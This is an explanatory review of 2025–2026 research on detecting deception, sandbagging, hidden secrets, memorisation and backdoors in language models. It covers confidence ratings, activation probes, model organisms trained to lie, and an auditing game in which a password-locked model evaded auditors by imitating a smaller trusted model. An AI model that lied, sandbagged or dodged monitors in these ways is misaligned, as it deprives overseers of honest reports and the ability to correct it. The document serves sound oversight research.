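*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings of confidence by asking models for two verbal confidence ratings after each answer. For reported belief, the model rates how likely the answer is to be factually correct. For commitment, it rates how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true. A lawyer who doubts a client's innocence but is ready to defend it would report low belief and high commitment. Each scale has ten labelled steps, which the paper converts to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95.

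They tested Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B under five system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

| Condition | What the system prompt requested |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An answer, after step-by-step reasoning |
| Persuasive | The correct answer, delivered as persuasively as possible |
| Plain Falsehood | A false answer, stated plainly |
| Credible Falsehood | A false answer that appears honest |
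| Inflated Falsehood | A false answer that appears honest, with maximum certainty |

The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each. DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios with conflicting motives or outside pressure, in fields such as health care and education. MASK supplied 334 items about known facts and disinformation. On ThoughtCrime, the models almost never deceived unless the prompt requested a falsehood. Even under the Neutral prompt, however, they deceived in 11% to 57% of responses on DeceptionBench and 8% to 27% on MASK, which Asad and colleagues call emergent deception.

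Another model, GPT-5-Nano, judged which responses were deceptive. Its input was the question, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but not the two ratings. Its instructions were to flag a response only on evidence of an attempt to mislead, so a wrong answer alone did not count.

When prompted to give false answers, the models generally reported low belief in them, with averages between 0.05 and 0.12 for every model, benchmark and falsehood prompt. Commitment was higher and varied more with the prompt. For Qwen on ThoughtCrime, commitment rose from 0.44 under the Credible Falsehood prompt to 0.85 under Inflated Falsehood, while belief was 0.07 and 0.05.

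The wording of the prompt may explain part of this contrast. The Inflated Falsehood prompt instructed the model to report the highest confidence it could justify, and the reply form labelled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence". A model that applied the instruction literally would have raised only the commitment rating. The result doesn't show that belief ratings would stay low if the instruction covered them too.

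### Detecting deception that nobody requested

When a prompt asks for a falsehood, the model's low belief in its response may simply reflect that instruction. A more demanding test uses only responses to the Neutral and Persuasive prompts, which don't ask for anything false. The table shows how well each signal separated deceptive responses from the others in this test. Low values are treated as suspicious for every signal except the last, for which high values are.

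| Signal (AUROC) | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Token confidence | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |
| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |

Belief had the highest AUROC in all four columns. For Qwen's Neutral responses on DeceptionBench, belief averaged 0.35 in deceptive answers and 0.81 in the rest, while commitment averaged 0.56 and 0.74. In both models, average commitment was higher than average belief in deceptive responses and lower in the others. The gap between commitment and belief helps describe deceptive answers, but it detected them less well than belief alone.

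Token confidence was weaker, and its direction depended on the model. Asad and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all tokens in a response, including the reasoning. When they pooled all five prompts on DeceptionBench, low token confidence predicted deception with an AUROC of 0.86 in GPT-OSS, 0.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in GLM. An auditor who learned from GPT-OSS to distrust low-probability responses would do worse than chance on GLM, where deceptive responses tended to have higher token probabilities.

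Belief's performance also varied by model. In GPT-OSS, its AUROC was only 0.60 on DeceptionBench and 0.68 on MASK. These values are imprecise because they come from 27 and 24 deceptive responses, respectively, but they give no reason to expect a new model to match the Qwen results. The paper's highest AUROC for belief, 0.99, comes from pooling all five prompts on ThoughtCrime. Asad and colleagues note that a pooled score partly measures which prompt produced the response.

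### What a low belief rating measures

Asad and colleagues tested whether low belief depended on the original prompt by showing each model the question and its final answer again in a new conversation, without the system prompt, reasoning or earlier ratings. Qwen and GLM rated their belief in their deceptive Neutral answers at 0.16 to 0.56 on average, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. The models could recognise many of the deceptive answers as doubtful from the question and answer alone.

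For GLM, however, the result depended on how the researchers asked. On DeceptionBench, its stated belief in the new conversation was 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.81 for the others. Its P(True) was 0.89 and 0.93, so an auditor who had only P(True) would have found little sign of deception. The researchers regard P(True) as unreliable for this model.

These AUROCs also don't show whether the signal can separate lies from mistakes. GPT-5-Nano normally labelled a response non-deceptive if it matched the reference answer, so the deceptive group contained few right answers and the other group contained many. A signal that detects false answers of any kind would therefore score well. To show that low belief detects lying specifically, researchers would have to compare lies with honest mistakes on questions of similar difficulty.

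The labels may also favour the belief rating because GPT-5-Nano looked for evidence of deliberate deception, and the best evidence was often in the tested model's written reasoning. A model that has just written that a claim is false would probably give that claim a low belief rating. Deception that leaves no trace in the reasoning would be less likely to be labelled as deception, and perhaps also less likely to get a low belief rating.

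The labels are uncertain. GPT-5-Nano agreed well with the majority verdict of human annotators, scoring 0.92 for deceptive responses on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But on a separate sample of 600 responses, it agreed with three other AI judges only 70% to 82% of the time.

Commitment detected deception less well than belief did, but it may indicate how much harm a deceptive answer could do. Human annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the ratings, and in 37 of 47 comparisons they judged the higher-commitment answer more likely to influence them. Asad and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,600 examples whose target answer was the unethical option. Under the Neutral prompt, this raised commitment by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, while average belief hardly changed. The training examples contained no confidence ratings, so the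 experiment doesn't test whether a developer could train a model to report high belief in its lies.

### False answers installed by training

Asad and colleagues used published backdoored models to test training that changes the answers themselves. These models answer yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contains an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning time, in which case they give the opposite answer. In six of the 12 combinations of model and trigger, the model showed this behaviour reliably enough and gave usable ratings. The researchers compared 877 false answers from these six with correct answers to prompts without the trigger.

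For Qwen2.5-72B with the name trigger, the signals failed to distinguish false answers from correct ones. Average belief was 0.87 in false answers and 0.89 in correct ones, and the AUROCs of belief, commitment and token confidence all fell between 0.45 and 0.56. When the trigger was a greeting, average belief in false answers was only 0.45 for the same base model. The result from one backdoor therefore didn't carry over to another in the same base model.

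In the other five combinations, AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for belief and commitment, and from 0.70 to 0.98 for token confidence. Token confidence often did better than belief in these combinations, although it had done worse on emergent deception in Qwen and GLM. This makes it hard to choose one signal in advance for an unknown problem.

Asad and colleagues say that the models with high belief in their false answers behave as though they believe them. The models might instead have learned to produce the false answer automatically and then rate it as they would any other answer. In either case, the model isn't knowingly asserting a falsehood, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the answer hasn't made an error, even though the auditor would miss the backdoor.

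Asad and colleagues argue that confidence can be a practical tool for detecting deception. Belief ratings require no access to token probabilities or activations, and they stayed low when prompts and fine-tuning made the models more committed to their deceptive answers. They limit this claim to the settings they tested, treat the ratings as reports rather than verified beliefs, and recommend using them alongside other forms of oversight. The data for Qwen and GLM support this limited claim, but they don't support using a standard threshold or clearing a model of deception because it rates its answers highly.

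### Four detectors on prompted lies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared confidence-based methods with other lie detectors on many more models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors:

- The chain-of-thought judge is a second model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation and any written reasoning but not the system prompt. It rates from 0 to 10 how sure it is that the model lied, and a rating of 8 or more counts as detection.
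- The Apollo probe is an activation probe trained on statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its score is the average over the tokens of the response, excluding the reasoning.
- The Did-You-Lie probe is an activation probe applied after the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message. It reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the model's token probabilities for its answers to 50 fixed yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie.

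For each follow-up question i, the last detector computes the difference

d_i = log p(yes) − log p(no)

and combines the 50 differences as σ(Σ w_i d_i + b), where training sets the weights w_i and the constant b. It works if lying changes how a model answers other questions, even ones about unrelated matters. The researchers trained this classifier and both probes separately for each model, then set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses from a general instruction dataset, Alpaca.

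To study prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues built a test from trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. The model answered once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a system prompt that induced a lie, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order. The full test contained about 5,000 responses and 64 prompts of each kind. Half of the lie-inducing prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if questioned.

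Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between detection accuracy and a general index of model ability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. This is some evidence against the worry that lies become harder to detect as models improve, at least when a prompt causes the model to lie.

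The trend is a weak predictor for any particular model. Kimi K2.6 ranked highest on the ability index, but the Did-You-Lie probe's accuracy on it was only 0.73. On Gemma 4 31B, the unrelated-questions classifier reached 0.94 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.68. The researchers couldn't train the unrelated-questions classifier on three of the models, because their reasoning can't be turned off.

The judge may have improved on newer models partly because their written reasoning gave it more to read. Its accuracy was 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, which writes out its reasoning, but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.60 on the Gemma 3 models, which answer without a reasoning stage.

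### The drop on trained lies

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms from two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind treats every user as a woman. When it translates a first-person text into French, it uses feminine forms, and its reasoning includes the claim that the user is female. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, the same claim appears in its reasoning, but it answers that it does not know. Other organisms conceal different habits, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves over rival models.

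To create each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt and had GPT-5.5 make small edits to them. They then fine-tuned the model on the responses without the prompt, which made the behaviour part of the model's weights.

The table compares median results on prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so guessing gives 0.5.

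| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The yes-or-no verdicts of the classifier based on token probabilities fell from good accuracy in the prompted tests to chance on the organisms. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's results for individual models give a prompted accuracy of 0.76 and 0.80 on the two base models, instead of 0.85.

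The Apollo probe's scores separate lies from honest answers better than its accuracy of 0.52 suggests. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52, even if most lies score somewhat higher than most honest answers. The probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, but the threshold set on ordinary responses no longer divides the two groups well.

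To check whether training or the kind of lie had caused the drop, the researchers gave Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt about the user's gender without fine-tuning the model. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. What they had learned from their training lies apparently didn't extend to denying knowledge about a user. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, so its lower accuracy on the trained version of this lie probably comes from fine-tuning.

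The chain-of-thought judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the lies. To be sure that an organism held the hidden belief, they removed responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. The judge reads the same reasoning, so it was tested only on cases where the evidence was visible.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals the truth in its reasoning for 60 of them. If a judge catches 57 of those 60 and none of the others, its detection rate is 95% after filtering and 57% on all the lies. The actual share of lies for which the reasoning doesn't reveal the truth is unknown. The 0.82 is a fair estimate for models that reason openly about what they conceal, but it doesn't apply to a model that keeps the truth out of its reasoning.

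### The corrected result for the Apollo probe

Thresholds also affected the Apollo probe's best-known result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that the released code apparently differed from the published description. They could reproduce the result only by keeping that discrepancy. When they corrected it, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

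The discrepancy was in how the program chose the threshold. According to the description, a response's score is the average of its token scores, and the threshold should be the value that 1% of honest responses exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all honest responses and used the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. The two thresholds can differ because long responses contribute more tokens to the pool and a single token's score can be far from its response's average.

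A detection rate of 73.2% at 1% false positives would still be useful for choosing responses to investigate, but the probe would miss about 27 out of 100 lies instead of 4. Only the cut-off changed, not the probe or its ranking of responses, so an AUROC would not have revealed the problem. An auditor who relies on a published detection rate therefore needs to check the threshold code as well as the probe.

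### Whether a trained model is lying

Every result on trained lies depends on the claim that the model believes the opposite of what it says. If researchers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may learn to produce the sentence in response to certain questions without representing it as false. In both cases, researchers would be wrong to label the answer a lie.

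Wrong labels can make a bad lie detector score higher than a good one. If 30 of 100 supposed lies are sincere, a perfect detector flags only the other 70, so its measured detection rate is 70%. A detector that responds to some side effect of fine-tuning instead of to lying would flag all 100 and score 100%.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For three families, including AuditBench, the creators had checked only that the models showed the intended behaviour. Asad and colleagues tested backdoored models from another of the seven families. Its creators had tested the models with triggers that did not appear in training, but Cooney and colleagues think a learned reflex could still explain the behaviour.

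Another problem is that many earlier model organisms are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. The ordinary version of this model falsely reported having four habits from AuditBench in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant answers, though nobody had trained it to have them. The rate was at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. Methods that ask a model about itself, such as belief ratings or did-you-lie questions, can't work well if the model's answers are unreliable.

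A dataset can mislabel an answer as a lie if its answer key is wrong. One published dataset labels an answer as a lie when a model gives the correct option in harmless contexts but a wrong one when the question looks dangerous. When Cooney and colleagues had an AI reviewer check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. The reviewer may also have made errors, but the difference suggests that some answers were labeled as lies because of errors in the key.

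To check whether their own organisms held the hidden beliefs, the researchers gave them questions that required the belief but didn't ask about it. On tasks such as translation, the organisms trained to assume a gender used the right one in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% for Qwen 3.6 27B. An organism trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. These results show that the belief influences behaviour outside the training questions, which a simple reflex would not explain, but they don't prove that the belief is present during every denial.

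Asad and colleagues found that a linear probe's ability to detect deception depended on when the activations were recorded. When they later showed Qwen and GPT-OSS their own deceptive responses, the models called 92% and 97% of them deceptive, respectively. The probe predicted the deception label from activations during this later judgement with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. On activations from when the models wrote the responses, it did no better than random directions. The models could recognise the deception afterwards, but the probe results gave no evidence that they had represented it while writing.

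Verifying that a model lied is also circular, because proving that it believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method already detects, and detectors may do better on those lies than they would on lies that no method can yet confirm.

### Implanted facts and the limits of truth probes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far training can change a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that all took a false claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

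The researchers measured three aspects of what they call belief depth. The first was whether the model used the claim in related tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write a program for a smart oven. The second was whether the model stuck to the claim when challenged, including in a debate with another model and after a prompt that said it had been trained on something false. The third was whether the model's activations for the claim resembled its activations for true statements.

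The models usually applied the implanted claims to new problems and defended them in debate, except when the claims were the most obvious falsehoods. In a partial replication with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, longer reasoning had almost no effect on the false beliefs. By these two tests, such a model sincerely believes the false claim, so its confidence in the claim gives an auditor no warning.

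For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false general-knowledge statements. In most cases, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, as probes that read a model's beliefs should.

The same probes gave similar results when a system prompt, without fine-tuning, persuaded the model of a false claim. But models often abandoned these claims when challenged. A standard truth probe may therefore respond to what a model accepts in the current conversation as well as to what it firmly believes. Researchers who use such a probe to confirm that a model organism holds a belief could mistake temporary acceptance for firm belief.

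In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each claim with a probe trained on the others. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

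Successful separation doesn't prove that the model secretly disbelieves the other claims. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have used traces of that style. Some beliefs also seemed to depend on the situation. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There is no single answer to whether such a model believes the law, and therefore to whether it is lying when it states it.

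These findings strengthen an older philosophical objection to lie detectors based on probes. A probe learns to predict the labels in its training data, and people can label only statements they can verify. Among those statements, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are widely believed or appear in textbooks, so the probe may learn one of those properties instead of truth. An auditor wants to use the probe where the truth differs from common belief or textbook content, or where nobody knows the answer, such as on a claim about the model's own goals. One partial check is to negate the statements. A probe that tracks truth should classify "the Earth does not orbit the Sun" as false, while one that responds to familiar content may still classify it as true.

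The objection also applies to a probe's numerical outputs. A probe is trained to output values that minimise its own training loss, and nothing in that training makes an output of 0.9 equal the model's degree of belief. By this argument, high accuracy on known facts can't show that a probe has found a model's beliefs, if language models have beliefs at all.

### The weak and strong hopes

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detection. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among several. It can be useful even if it responds to something that merely correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour, because auditors follow up its findings with other methods. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a certain hidden goal.

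A simple calculation shows how demanding the strong hope is. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% chance that a model holds a hidden belief and uses a detector that is right 91% of the time, both when the belief is present and when it is absent. If the detector finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.09 × 0.5 / (0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91 × 0.5) = 9%

which is still above 5%. An accuracy of 91% is what the best activation-based detector achieved on prompted lies in GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the study, despite extensive tuning. With an accuracy of 65%, the Did-You-Lie probe's median on the trained organisms, the remaining chance would be 35%. Asking more questions would help only to the extent that the detector's errors on them are independent, and a model with one consistent false denial may cause the same error every time.

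Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far from being realized, and the data support this conclusion. Nobody trained the model organisms to evade the detectors, as a determined adversary might. All 13 came from two similar base models and one training recipe, which can itself affect how easy a lie is to detect. Lies that arise in other ways could be easier or harder to detect.

The weak hope has better support. Ranking responses by low belief picked out deceptive ones much better than chance in Qwen and GLM, and the Did-You-Lie probe kept some information about trained lies. An auditor could use either to decide which transcripts to read first or which questions to rephrase and ask again. Finding nothing with these detectors should count as much weaker evidence, because they would have flagged nothing in the Qwen model with the name trigger, which gave false answers to 94%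 of the triggered questions.

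## Tests on sandbagging, hidden secrets and memorised text

An auditor looks for low confidence to find errors, but for unusually high confidence to find memorised text or backdoor outputs. Correct answers can also have such high confidence. A confidence value is therefore hard to interpret without comparison to similar cases in which the audit target is absent, and each target needs different comparison cases.

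### Answer letters under an instruction to sandbag

One possible signature of sandbagging is a change in the answer letters a model chooses. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this on 2,000 exam questions with ten options each. Three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters answered every question under an honest instruction and again under an instruction to underperform. Cacioli then computed the normalised entropy of the letters each model chose across all questions:

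H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k / log 10

Here p_k is the share of answers that used letter k. The value is 1 when a model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. An auditor can compute it from the answers alone, without token probabilities. But it describes a whole test, so it can't show which answers were deliberately wrong.

| Model | Entropy, honest | Entropy, told to underperform | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, told to underperform |
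|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.972 | 0.681 | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.969 | 0.974 | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.988 | 0.983 | 43.0% | 40.5% |

When Llama-3-8B underperformed, it chose E for 51% of the questions. The other two models hardly underperformed, so their results don't show whether sandbagging would change their choice of letters, only that the instruction alone doesn't lower entropy in every model.

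Cacioli first noticed this preference in a pilot study, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), which looked for scores below chance. In clinical tests, such a score suggests that a person recognises the right answers and avoids them. No model scored significantly below chance, but Llama-3-8B favoured E and F. The options were always in the same order, so the model might have chosen E and F for their content. In the later study, Cacioli rotated the options so that each had a new letter, and the model still chose E for 50% of the questions.

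The result for individual questions was less clear. The pre-registered test required the model to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions. It did so on 37.3%, which Cacioli reports as ambiguous. The model also still used some of the options' content. It chose E about 50% of the time, so if its choices had been unrelated to the content, it would have been right about 50% of the time when the correct answer was at E, but it was right 72% of the time.

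Cacioli gives three reasons for caution. The effect was found in one model under one explicit prompt. It also depends on the model taking a shortcut. A more capable sandbagger could recognise the right answer and pick plausible wrong ones at varied positions, which would leave the entropy high. Finally, nobody knows how often other unusual or stressful prompts would lower the entropy of an honest model. To measure that false positive rate, an auditor would need to test the same model under many prompts that don't ask it to underperform.

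*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) detects sandbagging with a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability from right and wrong answers to questions of known difficulty. One test flags unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 90% of runs with targeted sandbagging and 97% of runs with triggered sandbagging, but only 35% of runs in which the model underperformed uniformly. A second test, which compares the model's estimated ability with its past level, caught 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

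These tests use only whether answers are correct, so they are alternatives to confidence signals. They also detected sandbagging caused by a prompt. The comparison with past ability would not work on a model that had underperformed since its first evaluation.

### The sandbagging auditing game

A harder test is to audit a model whose developer has trained it to hide its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find which ones were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them. Cedar and Oak underperformed unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious.

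| Model | Red team's design | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on security tasks with tools, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

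In phase one, the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts and used activation probes, and classified only one model correctly. In phase two, the team could also train the models, and classified two correctly. The team's percentages probably overstate its certainty, because to win it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model.

Cedar shows how imitation can defeat methods that rely on outputs. The red team had trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to reproduce the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter one whenever the password was missing. The blue team had the smaller model as a trusted reference, so Cedar's mistakes resembled those of a model they knew to be honest. The blue team found no suspicious answers and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. They did not test token confidence or entropy. A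 close imitation would also defeat those signals and answer-letter entropy, as in the earlier example of two chemistry models with the same outputs.

Activation probes gave a correct warning about Cedar. To train them, the blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement from an existing dataset, and recorded the activations. The probes scored Cedar higher than the trusted reference across many tasks. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar also scored higher without its password than with it, even when they controlled for whether the answers were right. But during the game, the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off false alarms in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors had no way to remove that effect from the scores.

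The most useful method, which exposed Cedar, was to train each model on a single correct solution to a task and measure how much it improved. The blue team had no time to try this on Oak's security tasks, where the researchers later measured a gain of 35 percentage points. Oak's password had raised its score by only 13 points, so the gain is a poor estimate of how much ability a model is hiding. Honest models also improved, with Baobab gaining 10 points on hard science questions and the trusted reference gaining 10 on reasoning tasks. An auditor therefore needs to know how much an honest model of similar ability would gain from the same training.

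These results come from one team of auditors and a handful of models, too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also directly trained the models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues note that if a model decides for itself to sandbag, it might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist the training that exposed Cedar.

### Confidence in an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can use it to look for information that the other model has but leaves out of its output. The oracle may be wrong, so the auditor also needs to know how far to trust each answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence in its answers. The oracle's confidence gives no direct information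 about the audited model's confidence.

They used target models that each gave hints about one of 20 secret words but never named it. The target model reads a prompt such as "Hint me", and a program copies its activation vectors at the last ten tokens. The program adds the direction of each vector h to the oracle's own activation r at a matching position:

r' = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

‖r‖ is the length of r. The oracle then answers a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" It does not receive the target model's text. Without the activations, its input would be the same for every secret word, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

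The table gives the ranges across four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, each tested on 6,000 samples per method. Here AUROC measures whether an oracle's correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence value | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words (forced choice) | 0.922 to 0.959 | 0.078 to 0.131 |
| Agreement among 20 free answers | 0.724 to 0.887 | 0.057 to 0.177 |
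| Probability of the free answer | 0.666 to 0.905 | 0.037 to 0.255 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for confidence | 0.635 to 0.813 | 0.069 to 0.425 |
| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.404 to 0.531 | 0.562 to 0.783 |

Forced choice also made the oracles more accurate. They were correct 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 22% to 43% for the single free answers. Most wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. For example, the oracle wrote "secret" or "password" even when its activations favoured the right word over the other 19. Forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of these failures.

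The written confidence number was almost uninformative, and one oracle wrote 100 on nearly every sample. The probabilities of five confidence labels were more informative, although the most probable label was nearly always "very high". This fits the earlier evidence that a model's token probabilities can contain information missing from its verbal confidence.

When an auditor has no list of candidates, as is usual with an unknown secret, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among repeated answers. If the auditor has a few models with known secrets, five labelled words are enough to choose a good sampling temperature. Forced choice always returns a word from a list of candidates and makes their probabilities sum to one, even if the true secret is missing from the list.

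Every target model in this experiment had a secret, so the AUROCs show whether the oracle named the right word, not whether it could tell a model with a secret from one without. To establish that a model is hiding something, an auditor would need to ask the same questions of comparable models that hide nothing. All four oracles also came from one training recipe, and accuracy differed tenfold between some secret words.

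### Probability and memorised text

A model should assign a high probability to a passage it has memorised, but it may also do so for text it has never seen, because the text is predictable or the prompt reveals it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. The method worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also for a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

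Their solution is to compare each passage with matched controls, which are similar passages the model cannot have seen. For a passage s and N controls, they compute

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The score is the probability of the passage's continuation given its opening. The auditor chooses the highest acceptable false positive rate α in advance and claims memorisation only if p(s) is at most α. This is equivalent to requiring s to score above the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.

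Suppose an auditor has 19 controls whose three highest scores are 0.02, 0.004 and 0.001. With α = 10%, K is 0.10 × 20 = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest score, 0.004.

| Passage | Score | Controls at least as high | p(s) | Claim at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Memorised |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Memorised |
| C | 0.003 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No claim |

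If a passage is unseen and of the same kind as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It has a 2 in 20 chance of landing in the top two, so the test produces a false claim at most 10% of the time. With α = 5%, the threshold rises to 0.02 and only passage A passes. With α = 4%, no passage can pass because the smallest possible value of p(s) is 1/20, so an auditor who wants a stricter test needs more controls.

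The limit on false positives applies to each passage separately. In a search through 10,000 unseen passages at α = 1%, the auditor should expect up to about 100 false claims. The controls also have to be similar to the passages under test. If the controls are harder to predict, the threshold will be too low.

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data were collected. Given the first 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. The rate for unseen passages was therefore 24% of the apparent memorisation rate. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long exact match is much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

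The probability threshold for a continuation also depends on its length. In one comparison, the threshold was 0.95 for 10-token continuations and 0.0000089 for 50-token ones. A 10-token continuation with a probability of 0.95 at every token would fail because its total probability is 0.60, while a 50-token continuation with only 0.8 at every token would pass with a total of 0.000014. An auditor who used the same threshold for both lengths, or looked only at average token confidence, would misjudge at least one of them.

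The researchers compared each book in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a later book by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, they used the later book's highest score as the threshold for memorisation, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Each threshold comes from a single book, so this version of the test has no known false positive rate.

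A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorised, because another prompt might elicit it. The test therefore supports claims that a model has memorised a text, but cannot rule out memorisation.

### Output entropy and backdoors

A backdoored model can also produce text with unusually high confidence, because the attacker has trained it to give a fixed response to a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a trigger tends to collapse the entropy of the model's output. A request for a poem about joy normally has many reasonable continuations, so a sudden drop in entropy after a small change to the prompt would be suspicious.

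Microsoft's scanner uses entropy alongside other signs of a backdoor. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model's attention also focuses on the trigger in isolation, and the model tends to leak memorised pieces of its poisoned training data. The leaked text can supply candidate triggers for the scanner to test, which matters because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably never see the drop in entropy. The scanner needs the model's weights. AI News notes that outsiders therefore can't use it on models available only through a company's interface.

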